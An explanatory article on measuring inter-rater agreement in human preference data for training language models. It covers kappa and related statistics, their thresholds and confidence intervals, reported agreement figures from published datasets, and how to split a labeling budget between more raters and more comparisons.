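| Is the pair properly controlled? | 200 | 99.5% | 0.000 |
| Is this reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

Two raters judged whether the 200 pairs were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement is 0.995. The chance of both accepting a pair is 1 × 0.995, and the chance of both rejecting one is 0 × 0.005, so the agreement expected by chance (pe) is also 0.995 and kappa is 0. Kappa is always 0 when one rater gives every item the same answer and the other doesn't. If the second rater had accepted only 20 of the 200 pairs, raw agreement would have been 0.10 and kappa would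 still have been 0.

The result for natural and answerable requests is more informative. One rater rejected three of the 400 situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed on 97.75 percent of the situations, slightly less than the 97.77 percent expected by chance. If the three rejections had all been among the six, raw agreement would have risen by only 1.5 points, to 99.25 percent, but kappa would have risen from -0.01 to 0.66. With so few rejections, kappa depends almost entirely on a few items.

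Kappa is working correctly here. It measures whether raters single out the same exceptions, and as Lu and colleagues point out, agreement on the common answer doesn't show that they do. The first case had only one exception, which is too few to tell. The second had nine, and the raters agreed on none of them. Neither result shows that the raters were careless, since the items may have been good.

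When both raters give the same single answer to every item, po and pe are both 1, and kappa becomes 0 divided by 0. Lu and colleagues leave the table cell blank in this case. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, a 2026 survey of models for satellite data, reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which its raters agreed on all 14 models. The formula can't produce 0.00 here, because kappa under perfect agreement is either 1 or undefined.

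Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) chose AC1 for *TenetBench* before collecting any human labels, because kappa can be low despite high agreement when most labels fall in one category. Their benchmark tests whether language models help professionals breach their own codes of ethics. A language model judges the answers, and the main figures measure its agreement with specialists' labels after an adjudicator had settled their differences, rather than agreement among the specialists. On harmless requests, the judge's verdicts on whether an answer did what the user asked had an AC1 of 0.980 but a kappa of 0.545, because nearly all the verdicts fell in one category.

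The specialists also rated the quality of each task. A single label accounted for 98.2 percent of those ratings, and kappa fell to 0.000 even though the pair who agreed least matched on 94.9 percent of tasks. Two people assigning that label at random at the same rate would match about 96 percent of the time, so the high raw agreement doesn't show that the specialists noticed the same bad tasks.

Anichkov and colleagues chose AC1 in advance, so nobody could suspect them of picking the most flattering statistic afterwards. Their minimum of 0.60 is less demanding than it may seem, because if 83 percent of ratings fall into one of two categories, raters answering at random in those proportions would reach it. The researchers also report kappa. On the harmless requests, the AC1 of 0.980 means little by itself, and the kappa of 0.545 is better evidence that the judge and the specialists picked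 out many of the same exceptions.

A simpler remedy is to report agreement on each answer separately, as Menzner and Leidner recommend. Agreement on an answer is twice the number of items for which both raters chose it, divided by the total number of times either rater chose it. For the answerability question above, agreement on acceptance is 782/791, or 99 percent, and agreement on rejection is 0/9. Researchers can do better still by including enough items that deserve the rarer answer. PairPref's first question had a kappa of 0.985 because the raters saw roughly equal numbers of situations where the preference applied and where it didn't.

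### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often call a kappa "moderate" or "substantial", labels that come from a 1977 paper by the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. The right-hand column shows the raw agreement that corresponds to each of their kappa ranges for two-way comparisons in random order.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label | Equivalent raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 50% |
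| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | 50% to 60% |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | 60% to 70% |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | 70% to 80% |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | 80% to 90% |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | 90% to 100% |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. The limits don't reflect how good labels must be to train or test a language model.

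The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8 come from Klaus Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha above 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. He also wrote that the standard should depend on the consequences of a wrong conclusion, but others often omit this when they cite the numbers. Nedungadi and colleagues, for instance, call 0.667 the conventional minimum for tentative conclusions and describe their own score of 0.60 as moderate agreement below it. With two options instead of four, the same raw agreement would have produced a score much further below 0.667.

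These cut-offs are also a poor fit for preference data. If each rater independently has a probability p of choosing the better response, the expected kappa is (2p - 1)². In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 between the two responses' scores gives a p of 73 percent and a kappa of about 0.21. A kappa of 0.667 requires p to be about 91 percent, and 0.8 requires nearly 95 percent. A developer who insisted on either would have to collect mostly comparisons with an obvious winner, though reward models most need data on close comparisons.

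The labels mean even less when researchers apply them to statistics other than kappa. *RupeeBias* applies the Landis and Koch bands to PABAK. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events in videos, applies them to AC1 and describes its values as "substantial to near-perfect". For its surgery videos, raw agreement was 83 percent and AC1 was 0.782. If the raters were accepting or rejecting items, those two numbers imply a pooled kappa between about 0.1 and 0.3, which is slight or fair on the Landis and Koch scale.

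James notes that the thresholds aren't universally accepted and cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace them with benchmarks from replication. Under this proposal, a developer would have a second group of raters repeat the task to see what level of agreement is achievable.

### Confidence intervals and comparisons between datasets

A kappa is an estimate from a sample of comparisons, and small samples give unreliable estimates. For two-way comparisons in random order, the standard error of kappa is about

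2 × √(po(1 - po)/N)

where N is the number of comparisons. With 73 percent agreement on 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.089 and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.29 to 0.63. That range covers parts of three Landis and Koch bands. With 1,000 comparisons it narrows to between 0.40 and 0.52. Two datasets with kappas of 0.46 and 0.26 look very different, but if each value comes from 100 comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

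A significance test is a poor substitute for a confidence interval because agreement can be significantly better than chance and still be weak. With 1,000 comparisons and chance agreement of 50 percent, raw agreement of 54 percent is significantly better than chance, but kappa is only 0.08.

When no simple formula applies, researchers generally use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with repeats allowed, and compute the statistic again. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results forms the interval. Items that belong together need to be drawn as a block, because treating related judgments as independent would usually make the interval too narrow. Lu and colleagues drew whole pairs of situations 5,000 times and got an interval of 0.965 to 1.000 around their kappa of 0.985. Anichkov and colleagues had 1,200 verdicts on conflicting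 requests from only 279 tasks, so they drew whole tasks.

The bootstrap can't give a useful interval for the kappa of 0 on the 200 PairPref pairs. The first rater accepted every pair, so kappa is either 0 or undefined in each new sample. The interval would run from 0 to 0, which looks perfectly precise but reflects a single disagreement. An interval from resampling comparisons also applies only to the raters who took part. If there were just two, a developer can learn little from it about how another two would rate.

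Agreement values from different datasets can't be ranked against each other, even when they are precise. The ten graded comparisons above gave results from 0.39 to 0.89, depending on the weights and on whether the grade counted at all. Tie options, lopsided categories and the choice of statistic also change the result. A developer can raise kappa by removing ratings that disagree. An average of several ratings is also more reliable than a single rating, so values for averages aren't directly comparable with values for individual ratings.

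Kappa also depends on how many of the comparisons are easy. Suppose raters pick the better response 95 percent of the time when the choice is easy and 60 percent of the time when it is close. A dataset with equal numbers of both has an expected kappa of 0.43. If three-quarters of the comparisons are easy, the expected kappa for the same raters rises to 0.62, and their agreement goes from "moderate" to "substantial". A developer who compares a strong model with a weak one will therefore tend to report better agreement than one who compares two versions of the same model.

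When researchers release individual ratings, others can remove some of these differences by reducing each rating to which response the rater preferred and applying the same statistic to every dataset. This doesn't remove differences in how difficult the comparisons are, so researchers can tell whether one group of raters agrees more than another only if both groups judge the same comparisons.

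## How far raters agree in preference datasets

Two raters who compare the same pair of responses usually choose the same one 60 to 80 percent of the time. If the responses are in random order and ties aren't allowed, this corresponds to a kappa of 0.2 to 0.6. The published figures are hard to compare because they come from different tasks and raters. The most useful studies use the same response pairs and change the question or the raters, but there are only a few of these studies.

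### Early figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

In an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of four texts. They agreed with the researchers 38 percent of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 44 percent of the time on a task about the sentiment of a text, compared with 25 percent for guessing. If each option is equally likely by chance, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.17 and 0.25. OpenAI had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information, but found it hard to use them to judge how well a rater was doing.

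Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare pairs of summaries and kept in close touch with them through a shared chat room and office hours. The raters agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. On a subset of the data, the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, give or take four points, so inexperience can't explain much of the raters' disagreement. When measuring agreement between raters and researchers, the researchers excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent. This usually raises agreement, because people tend to be indifferent about close comparisons.

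*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt and agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time. The gap is too large for the margins of error to explain. The first group was screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, which wouldn't necessarily make them agree about ordinary responses.

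OpenAI also split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had trained on. The 69.6 percent figure is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, but a model can exceed that rate. If two raters agree 72.6 percent of the time, a model that always picks the more popular response will match a single rater between 73 and 84 percent of the time. The upper figure applies if raters split in the same proportion on every comparison, and the lower one if they are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest.

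Anthropic's researchers described their 63 percent agreement with crowdworkers as "poor" compared with OpenAI's results. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they explain that they assessed their most prolific crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers had guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. Testing that guess would also require the agreement rate for weaker writers.

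When Meta tested its finished chat models on about 4,000 prompts, three people judged each comparison. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 and AC2 because it found them the most stable statistics across different kinds of measurement. That stability is useful for tracking a single project but less useful for comparing projects, since AC1 and kappa can differ widely on lopsided data.

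### Datasets with several ratings per item

MultiPref, an open dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons rated by 227 people. Two specialists and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each comparison. Each rater declared a tie or chose one response as slightly or significantly better. Zhang and colleagues calculated a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for these ratings.

Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement in HelpSteer2, after restoring the comparisons that NVIDIA had dropped, giving about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. HelpSteer2 raters scored both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so Zhang and colleagues inferred each rater's preference from the difference. They treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The weighted kappa was 0.389. NVIDIA reported higher kappas, but calculated them on the ratings that remained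 after filtering.

HelpSteer2's raters appear to have agreed more than MultiPref's, judging by both the kappas and the share of comparisons with "diverging preferences", where raters chose different responses and at least one felt strongly. That share was 24 percent in HelpSteer2 and 39 percent in MultiPref. But raters strongly preferred opposite responses on 15 percent of HelpSteer2 comparisons and only 11 percent of MultiPref ones. A developer who cares most about these direct conflicts would therefore rank MultiPref higher on agreement.

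The number of raters also affects these shares. If each rater has an 80 percent chance of choosing the better response, three raters will split on 48 percent of comparisons and four will split on 59 percent. Kappa doesn't have this problem, because it is based on agreement between pairs of raters.

Four ratings per comparison can also give a rough sign of how strong a preference is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use agreement among raters this way in *ResponseRank*, though they warn that such signals are noisy.

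*HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, also has four ratings per comparison. The raters were native English speakers with a university degree and an approval rating above 99 percent on the recruitment site Prolific. Their "leave-one-out" agreement was 67.0 percent. This statistic normally compares each rater with the majority of the others, which is more predictable than a single rater. If all comparisons were equally hard and had no ties, 67 percent would correspond to about 62 percent agreement between two raters.

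Two studies from 2026 used five raters per item. For UPHELD, the dataset in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, raters read a reply written by a person and one from a model, without knowing which was which. They judged how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's reply was a reasonable continuation of the conversation. These judgments aren't preferences in the usual sense. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.33.

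Zhang and Su (2026), in *DramaGrow*, had five people compare AI-written scripts for short Chinese television dramas. Each comparison involved two versions of a scene, an episode or a whole five-episode series. Raters could say that the versions were hard to distinguish, and they had to give a reason and quote a passage as evidence. They spent about five minutes on each judgment. The votes on the first 96 pairs divided as follows:

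| Largest number of votes for one answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 54 |
| 4 of 5 | 20 |
| 3 of 5 | 21 |
| 2 of 5 (a 2-2-1 split) | 1 |

Fleiss' kappa was 0.558. If the three-vote results were all 3 to 2 splits, any two raters agreed about 78 percent of the time. Thirty of the 96 pairs compared a script with a deliberately damaged copy, which might have made agreement higher than it would be on ordinary scripts. But the same raters were unanimous on 81 of another 135 pairs without such damage, or 60 percent, compared with 56 percent in the first set.

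Zhang and Su also conclude that four votes out of five is the smallest margin that stays stable when the panel changes. This follows from arithmetic and would be true of any five raters. Removing one or two people from a 4 to 1 vote can't change the winner, whereas removing two people from a 3 to 2 vote reverses the result in three of the ten possible cases.

The next table brings together the agreement figures for all these datasets before anyone removed ratings because they conflicted.

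| Source | Task | Scale | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Reddit summaries | Best of four | A rater and an author | 38% raw |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Choice between two | Usually one, with a shared subset | 72% raw |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Responses to varied prompts | Ranking of four to nine | Overlap between contractors | 72.6% raw; 77.3% in the second group |
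| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Turns in a conversation | Choice between two | A crowdworker and a researcher | About 63% raw |
| *HREF* | Responses to instructions | Choice between two | 4 | 67.0% leave-one-out |
| MultiPref, from Zhang and colleagues | Responses to user requests | Five grades, including a tie | 4 | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
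| HelpSteer2, from Zhang and colleagues | Responses to user requests | Difference between two scores | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| UPHELD | Similarity and reasonableness of a reply | Two to five grades | 5 | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.33; about 25% unanimous |
| Zhang and Su | AI-written drama | Either version, or hard to distinguish | 5 | Fleiss' kappa 0.558; 56% unanimous |

These tasks differ too much for their results to show whether raters agree more or less than they used to. The two figures from 2026 are far apart and come from tasks with little in common. The DramaGrow kappa is about twice the MultiPref kappa, but DramaGrow's five raters explained every choice, and nobody knows how they would have judged MultiPref's comparisons.

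### Easy and hard comparisons

Agreement within Stiennon and colleagues' own research team depended a lot on how hard the comparison was. The researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. These rates correspond to kappas of 0.30 and 0.60, so one team doing one task produced a range that covers most of the two-way figures above. Agreement among the hired raters ranged from 65 to 85 percent, though this partly reflects differences in skill.

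The researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion can increase agreement by correcting a misreading or by leading people to defer to a confident colleague, and the agreement rate does not distinguish between the two.

In HREF, agreement ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 task categories. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since each category contains only part of the data. In UPHELD, raters agreed most on two kinds of control item, reworded copies of the human reply and replies chosen at random, where the right answer was usually obvious. UPHELD also tested a question about which of two replies was more reasonable, but dropped it after a pilot study because raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another.

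Agreement should therefore fall as a developer's models improve, if the developer keeps comparing the models' best responses with each other. Lower agreement on a new batch of data doesn't show that the raters have become careless. Stiennon and colleagues put the same type of easy comparison into most batches, so that any drift in raters' choices on those comparisons would reveal a change in their standards.

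### Narrower questions

An overall preference can combine several judgments. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested the effect of separating them. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately for responses from the same collection round, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. Quality inspectors approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels they checked, but less than 80 percent of the overall ones.

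The likely reason is that a rater who gives a single answer must weigh safety against helpfulness, and people weigh them differently. When raters answer separate questions about the two, the developer makes that tradeoff instead, during training. OpenAI handled the same conflict in InstructGPT by instructing raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests.

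Raters sometimes agree more about safety than about helpfulness. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed 86 percent of the time on harmlessness and 70 percent on helpfulness, whereas in *Safe RLHF* agreement was higher on helpfulness. Before choosing a response, the *RMB* students picked the five most important items from a list of features that a good answer might have. The two studies used different responses, so the reversal may have more to do with the responses than with the questions.

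In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked raters which response was better and also asked about single qualities, such as which response was more specific. Seven people judged 23 cases, 21 of which the researchers had selected because language models disagreed about the winner. The raters agreed on the better response 62.1 percent of the time and on the single qualities 92.3 percent of the time. They seem to have mostly seen the same differences but disagreed about which ones mattered.

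The evidence from people is limited to only 55 judgments, each about one quality in a particular case. The same study's larger test, which used language models as judges, suggests that agreement is high on average but lower for some qualities. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5 percent of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2 percent on which was more factually accurate. If people are similar, narrower questions would help least with factual accuracy, where developers most need a reliable answer.

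### Scoring responses separately or side by side

Many developers ask raters to choose between two responses because they expect this to be more reliable than scoring each one separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two of 33 graduate students judged each comparison. In one task, a student scored each response from 1 to 5 without seeing the other. In the second, the student saw both, chose one or neither, and said whether the chosen response was a little or much better. The same students did both tasks on the same material at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

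The two formats produced almost the same agreement. With the responses side by side, two students gave the same answer 59 percent of the time, and weighted kappa was 0.40. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred preferences from the separate scores, the figures were 54 percent and 0.38. In the side-by-side task, students chose opposite responses on 19 percent of comparisons, and on another 22 percent only one student had a preference. Since a fifth of all answers were "no preference", these numbers imply that two students who both picked a winner picked the same one about 72 percent of the time. That rate is close to OpenAI's figures, although OpenAI gave its raters much more guidance.

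Each student's answers matched across the two formats only 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different students matched within one format. The weighted kappa was somewhat higher for the same student across formats, at 0.50, than for different students, so students agreed with themselves more than with each other. Some of the disagreement between people may come from individuals who would answer differently on another day. We can't tell how much from this study, because nobody did the same task twice and the change of format may have affected their answers.

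Dsouza and Kovatchev then checked whether the same items were hard to rate in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if the two students' ratings differed by three points or more. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Chance alone would give a little over 0.1. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

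Two raters per item are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose half of all items are contestable, and two ratings of a contestable item have a 25 percent chance of being three points apart. Each format would then flag about 12.5 percent of items, close to the 10 to 13 percent in the study, and the overlap would be 0.25 even if the format made no difference.

When the researchers removed the 13 percent of side-by-side comparisons with the largest differences, the weighted kappa for the students' choices rose from 0.40 to 0.64. The table above leaves out filtered kappas because filtering can raise kappa this much.

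To see how much the choice of raters matters, Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the students with language models. Most pairs of models had a weighted kappa above 0.8, higher than the students' agreement, but most of those pairs consisted of a model and its instruction-tuned version, which share most of their training. The items that were ambiguous for the models also differed from those that divided the students, with an overlap below 0.07. High agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a comparison is clear to people.

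### Trained and untrained raters

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared two groups of raters on 209 pairs of responses from a model made by the Chinese company Baichuan. The prompts covered subjects including general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was made up of highly educated staff who had gone through several rounds of training in this kind of work, and the other was hired from the general public. Both groups judged whether the first response in each pair was better than, as good as or worse than the second.

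The groups gave the same answer on 70 percent of the 209 pairs, with a margin of error of about six points either way. They chose opposite winners on only 4.5 percent. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

Yan and colleagues also report that, on pairs with a winner, the two groups agreed 77 percent of the time and made opposite choices 6.5 percent of the time. The remaining 16.5 percent is unexplained, which suggests that they excluded only one group's ties. On pairs where both groups picked a winner, agreement works out to about 92 percent. That is far above the 72 percent for the graduate students, possibly because many of the prompts had answers that a rater could check.

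The same researchers found 64 percent agreement between GPT-4 and the trained group, but they measured it on 85 pairs selected mainly because the two human groups disagreed on them. These pairs were harder than the original 209, so comparing GPT-4's result with the human one is unfair. The researchers nevertheless cite it as a sign that AI raters are less consistent with experts than people are.

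It is also impossible to tell from the 70 percent figure whether training made a difference. If two trained raters would also agree only 70 percent of the time, the groups would differ no more than any two people do. To find out, a researcher would need to measure agreement within each group as well as between them. MultiPref would allow this because it has two raters of each kind on every comparison.

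## More raters or more comparisons

Raters disagree so often that one person's rating can be a poor predictor of the next person's. Two more ratings of the same comparison would make its label more reliable, but the same money could pay for ratings of two new comparisons. New comparisons are the better use of the money more often than one might expect. The main exceptions are when comparisons cost much more to prepare than to rate, and when the data will be used to test how well a model predicts the spread of human opinion.

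### How often a majority is right

Suppose each comparison has one right answer, each rater finds it with probability q, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement is

po = q² + (1 - q)²

Solving for q gives (1 + √(2po - 1))/2, if raters are right more often than not. For 73 percent agreement, q is about 0.84. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

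q³ + 3q²(1 - q)

With q at 0.84 this comes to 0.93, so two extra ratings cut the share of wrong labels from 16 percent to 7 percent.

| Raw agreement | One rater is right | A majority of three is right | A majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

The gains from adding raters shrink quickly. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) point out in *Get Another Label?* that if each rater is right 90 percent of the time, going from three raters to eleven adds little accuracy.

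When raters differ in skill, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater alone. If three raters judge independently and are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 78.8 percent of the time. A developer who knows which of them is best would get more accurate answers by asking only that person. The majority can be more accurate when the raters are closer in skill. If they are right 65, 70 and 75 percent of the time, their majority is right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the best rater.

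### Obvious comparisons and coin flips

These figures are too optimistic if some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose half are obvious, so every rater gets them right, and half are so close that raters choose at random. Two raters will then agree on all the obvious comparisons and half of the close ones, or 75 percent overall. From that agreement rate, the formula above would put q at 0.85 and the accuracy of a majority of three at 94 percent. In fact a single rater picks the better response 75 percent of the time, and a majority of three or thirty does no better, because a majority vote on the close comparisons is still right only half the time.

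Real data should lie between these cases, and we can check this roughly with OpenAI's figures. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, and the researchers were as reliable as the raters, a majority of three raters should match a researcher's choice 78 percent of the time. If 44 percent of comparisons were obvious and the rest were coin flips, the majority should match 72 percent of the time, no better than a single rater. The team found 77 percent, close to the figure for equally hard comparisons. But they left out comparisons on which someone was indifferent, which probably removed many of the coin flips.

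Five votes per comparison allow a better check, and the votes that Zhang and Su collected on AI-written drama are less encouraging. If their three-vote results were all 3 to 2 splits, raw agreement was about 78 percent. The table shows how the votes should have divided in each case at that rate.

| Split | Every comparison equally hard | Some obvious, the rest coin flips | Zhang and Su's raters |
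|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 52% | 59% | 56% |
| 4 to 1 | 37% | 14% | 21% |
| 3 to 2 | 12% | 27% | 22% |

The actual votes are closer to the coin-flip case. For these raters, one person's choice predicts another's 78 percent of the time, and the majority choice of three people predicts a further person's choice 80 percent of the time. If every comparison were equally difficult, the second figure would be 84 percent, so the two extra raters produced about a third of the improvement that the simple formula predicts.

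A developer with only three ratings per comparison can't run this check. With three raters and two options, raw agreement fully determines the share of unanimous votes, no matter how difficulty varies. Telling the cases apart requires at least four ratings per comparison, but only for a small sample of comparisons.

### The reliability of an average

Some developers record the average of several ratings instead of a majority, as NVIDIA does with its six-grade scale. Let b be the variance between comparisons, which measures how much the typical rating changes from one comparison to another. Let w be the variance within a comparison, which measures how much raters differ about the same one. The reliability of a single rating is the share of the total variance that comes from the comparisons:

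ρ = b/(b + w)

Averaging K independent ratings divides w by K and leaves b alone, so the reliability of the average is

b/(b + w/K) = Kρ/(1 + (K - 1)ρ)

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. It gives the expected correlation between the average ratings of two groups of K raters each who judge the same comparisons. Kappa is a reasonable substitute for ρ, as is quadratic weighted kappa on a graded scale.

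| Reliability of one rating | Three ratings | Five ratings | Ten ratings | Ratings needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27, as in MultiPref | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 11 |
| 0.39, as in HelpSteer2 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 7 |
| 0.46, or 73% agreement on two-way choices | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 5 |

Few developers would pay for 11 ratings per comparison, and few need to. The target of 0.8 makes sense when each label has to be reliable by itself, for example because a rater's pay depends on matching it, but much less sense for a training set, where the reward model combines thousands of labels.

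Adding raters can also make the average rating more reliable without making the majority any better at picking the correct winner. When half the comparisons are obvious and half are coin flips, reliability rises from 0.50 with one rating to 0.75 with three and 0.91 with ten, but the majority's accuracy stays the same. The extra ratings show which comparisons are close, which helps a developer who plans to train on the distribution of votes but not one who will record only the winner.

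### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer wants to estimate an average over many comparisons, such as how often a new model beats an old one. With N comparisons and K ratings of each, the variance of the estimate is

(b + w/K)/N

If a new comparison costs c and a rating costs r, the total cost is N(c + Kr). For a fixed budget, minimizing the variance means minimizing (b + w/K)(c + Kr). Multiplied out, this contains two terms that depend on K. One of them, brK, grows with K, and the other, wc/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

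K = √((w × c)/(b × r))

The best number of raters per comparison is the square root of a ratio. The numerator is the variance within comparisons times the cost of a new comparison, and the denominator is the variance between comparisons times the cost of a rating. More ratings per comparison are worth buying when raters differ a lot about the same comparison or when new comparisons are expensive.

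For example, suppose ρ is 0.27, so w/b is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. If a specialist charges $10 to write a prompt and each rating costs $2, the best K is √(2.7 × 10/2), or about 3.7. The table shows what $10,000 buys.

| Ratings per comparison | Comparisons | Margin of error (four ratings = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 833 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 625 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 555 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 333 | 1.12 |

Any number of ratings from two to seven keeps the margin of error within about 5 percent of the minimum, so the exact number matters little in that range.

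When prompts are cheap, it is better to collect fewer ratings per comparison. If the developer takes prompts from a public collection, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, a new comparison might cost ten cents. The best number of ratings per comparison, K, is then 0.4, which in practice means one. When new comparisons are free, one rating per comparison is always best for estimating an average, however much raters disagree.

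This calculation uses the ρ for the quantity being estimated. For a win rate, that is the kappa for choices recorded as "new model" or "old model", which can be much lower than the kappa for the same choices recorded by screen position. The calculation also assumes that each comparison gets its own random sample of raters. If the same few people judge everything, their shared habits add an error that more comparisons or more ratings from them won't remove.

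### Training on single or repeated labels

Training is harder to analyze because a reward model has to learn a pattern and not just an average, but a rough rule still helps. If the right answer is coded as +1 and the wrong one as -1, a label that is right with probability q has an average value of q - (1 - q), or 2q - 1. Scattered mistakes therefore weaken the pattern by a factor of 2q - 1 while leaving about the same amount of random variation around it. The number of examples needed to detect a pattern grows with the inverse square of its strength, so N such labels are roughly as useful as N(2q - 1)² perfect ones.

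The next table applies this rule to 3,000 ratings. Its last column gives the break-even cost of preparing a new comparison, measured in ratings. Above that cost, three ratings per comparison are the better choice.

| Each rater is right | Value of 3,000 single labels | Value of 1,000 majority labels | Break-even cost of a new comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 88 | 0.7 ratings |
| 70% | 480 | 323 | 1.0 |
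| 84% | 1,387 | 744 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1,920 | 891 | 4.1 |

Single labels do better in every row if new comparisons are free, and their advantage grows as raters improve. Repeated labels become competitive when raters are inaccurate or comparisons are expensive. These results are approximate because they assume that mistakes are random, that further comparisons still teach the model something new, and that the model averages over similar examples instead of memorizing each label.

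Sheng and colleagues showed how the rule can fail. They took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped the labels at a chosen rate and trained decision trees on the results. In a dataset of mushroom descriptions, when labels were right 80 percent of the time, labeling new mushrooms worked better than relabeling a fixed set of 50, as the rule predicts. When labels were right only 60 percent of the time, relabeling a fixed set of 100 worked better, even though new mushrooms were free and the rule again predicts that labeling them would work better.

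The type of model probably explains this. A decision tree can grow small branches to fit individual wrong labels, so adding more bad labels doesn't reliably cancel the old ones. After 5,100 labels, each of the 100 relabeled mushrooms had about 51 votes, enough for the majority to be right about 93 percent of the time. The tree could then learn from a small but fairly clean dataset.

Sheng and colleagues' results fit the rule when new examples weren't free. With labels that were right 60 percent of the time and new examples that cost three times as much as a label, five labels per example beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Choosing which examples to relabel worked better still than treating them all alike.

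Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. As they added more noise to the labels, relabeling old examples became more useful relative to collecting new ones.

#### Learning who the good raters are

Ashish Khetan and his colleagues calculated how accurate raters must be for labeling more examples once each to work better than labeling fewer examples several times. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, the threshold for a choice between two categories is 82.5 percent correct. If all comparisons were equally hard, raters who agree 73 percent of the time would be correct 84 percent of the time, just above the threshold, and raters who agree 63 percent of the time would be correct 75 percent of the time, below it. Khetan and his colleagues derived the threshold from an upper bound on the model's error, and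 in their experiments single labels also worked better with much less accurate raters.

Their training method has two steps. First, they train a model on the raw labels and compare each rater's labels with the model's predictions. A careful rater will match the model more often than someone who guesses. Then they retrain the model, giving less weight to raters who seem unreliable. This works with one label per example, as long as each rater has labeled many examples. Older methods judge raters by comparing their labels on the same examples, so they need more than one label per example.

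In one test, the researchers simulated raters, about 20 percent of whom were always right while the rest guessed at random. Under a fixed budget, the new method did best with one label per example, while an older method improved as the number of labels per example rose from one to five.

The result was the same with real raters. The MS-COCO image collection has labels from about nine crowdworkers per image. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, the new method again worked best when as many images as possible received one annotation each.

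On the same data, training on the majority vote of all nine workers gave a score of 0.433, and the new method raised it to 0.451. Training on the collection's final, checked annotations gave 0.512. Those annotations had an advantage because they also served as the answer key, but the gap suggests that extra votes are a poor replacement for careful checking.

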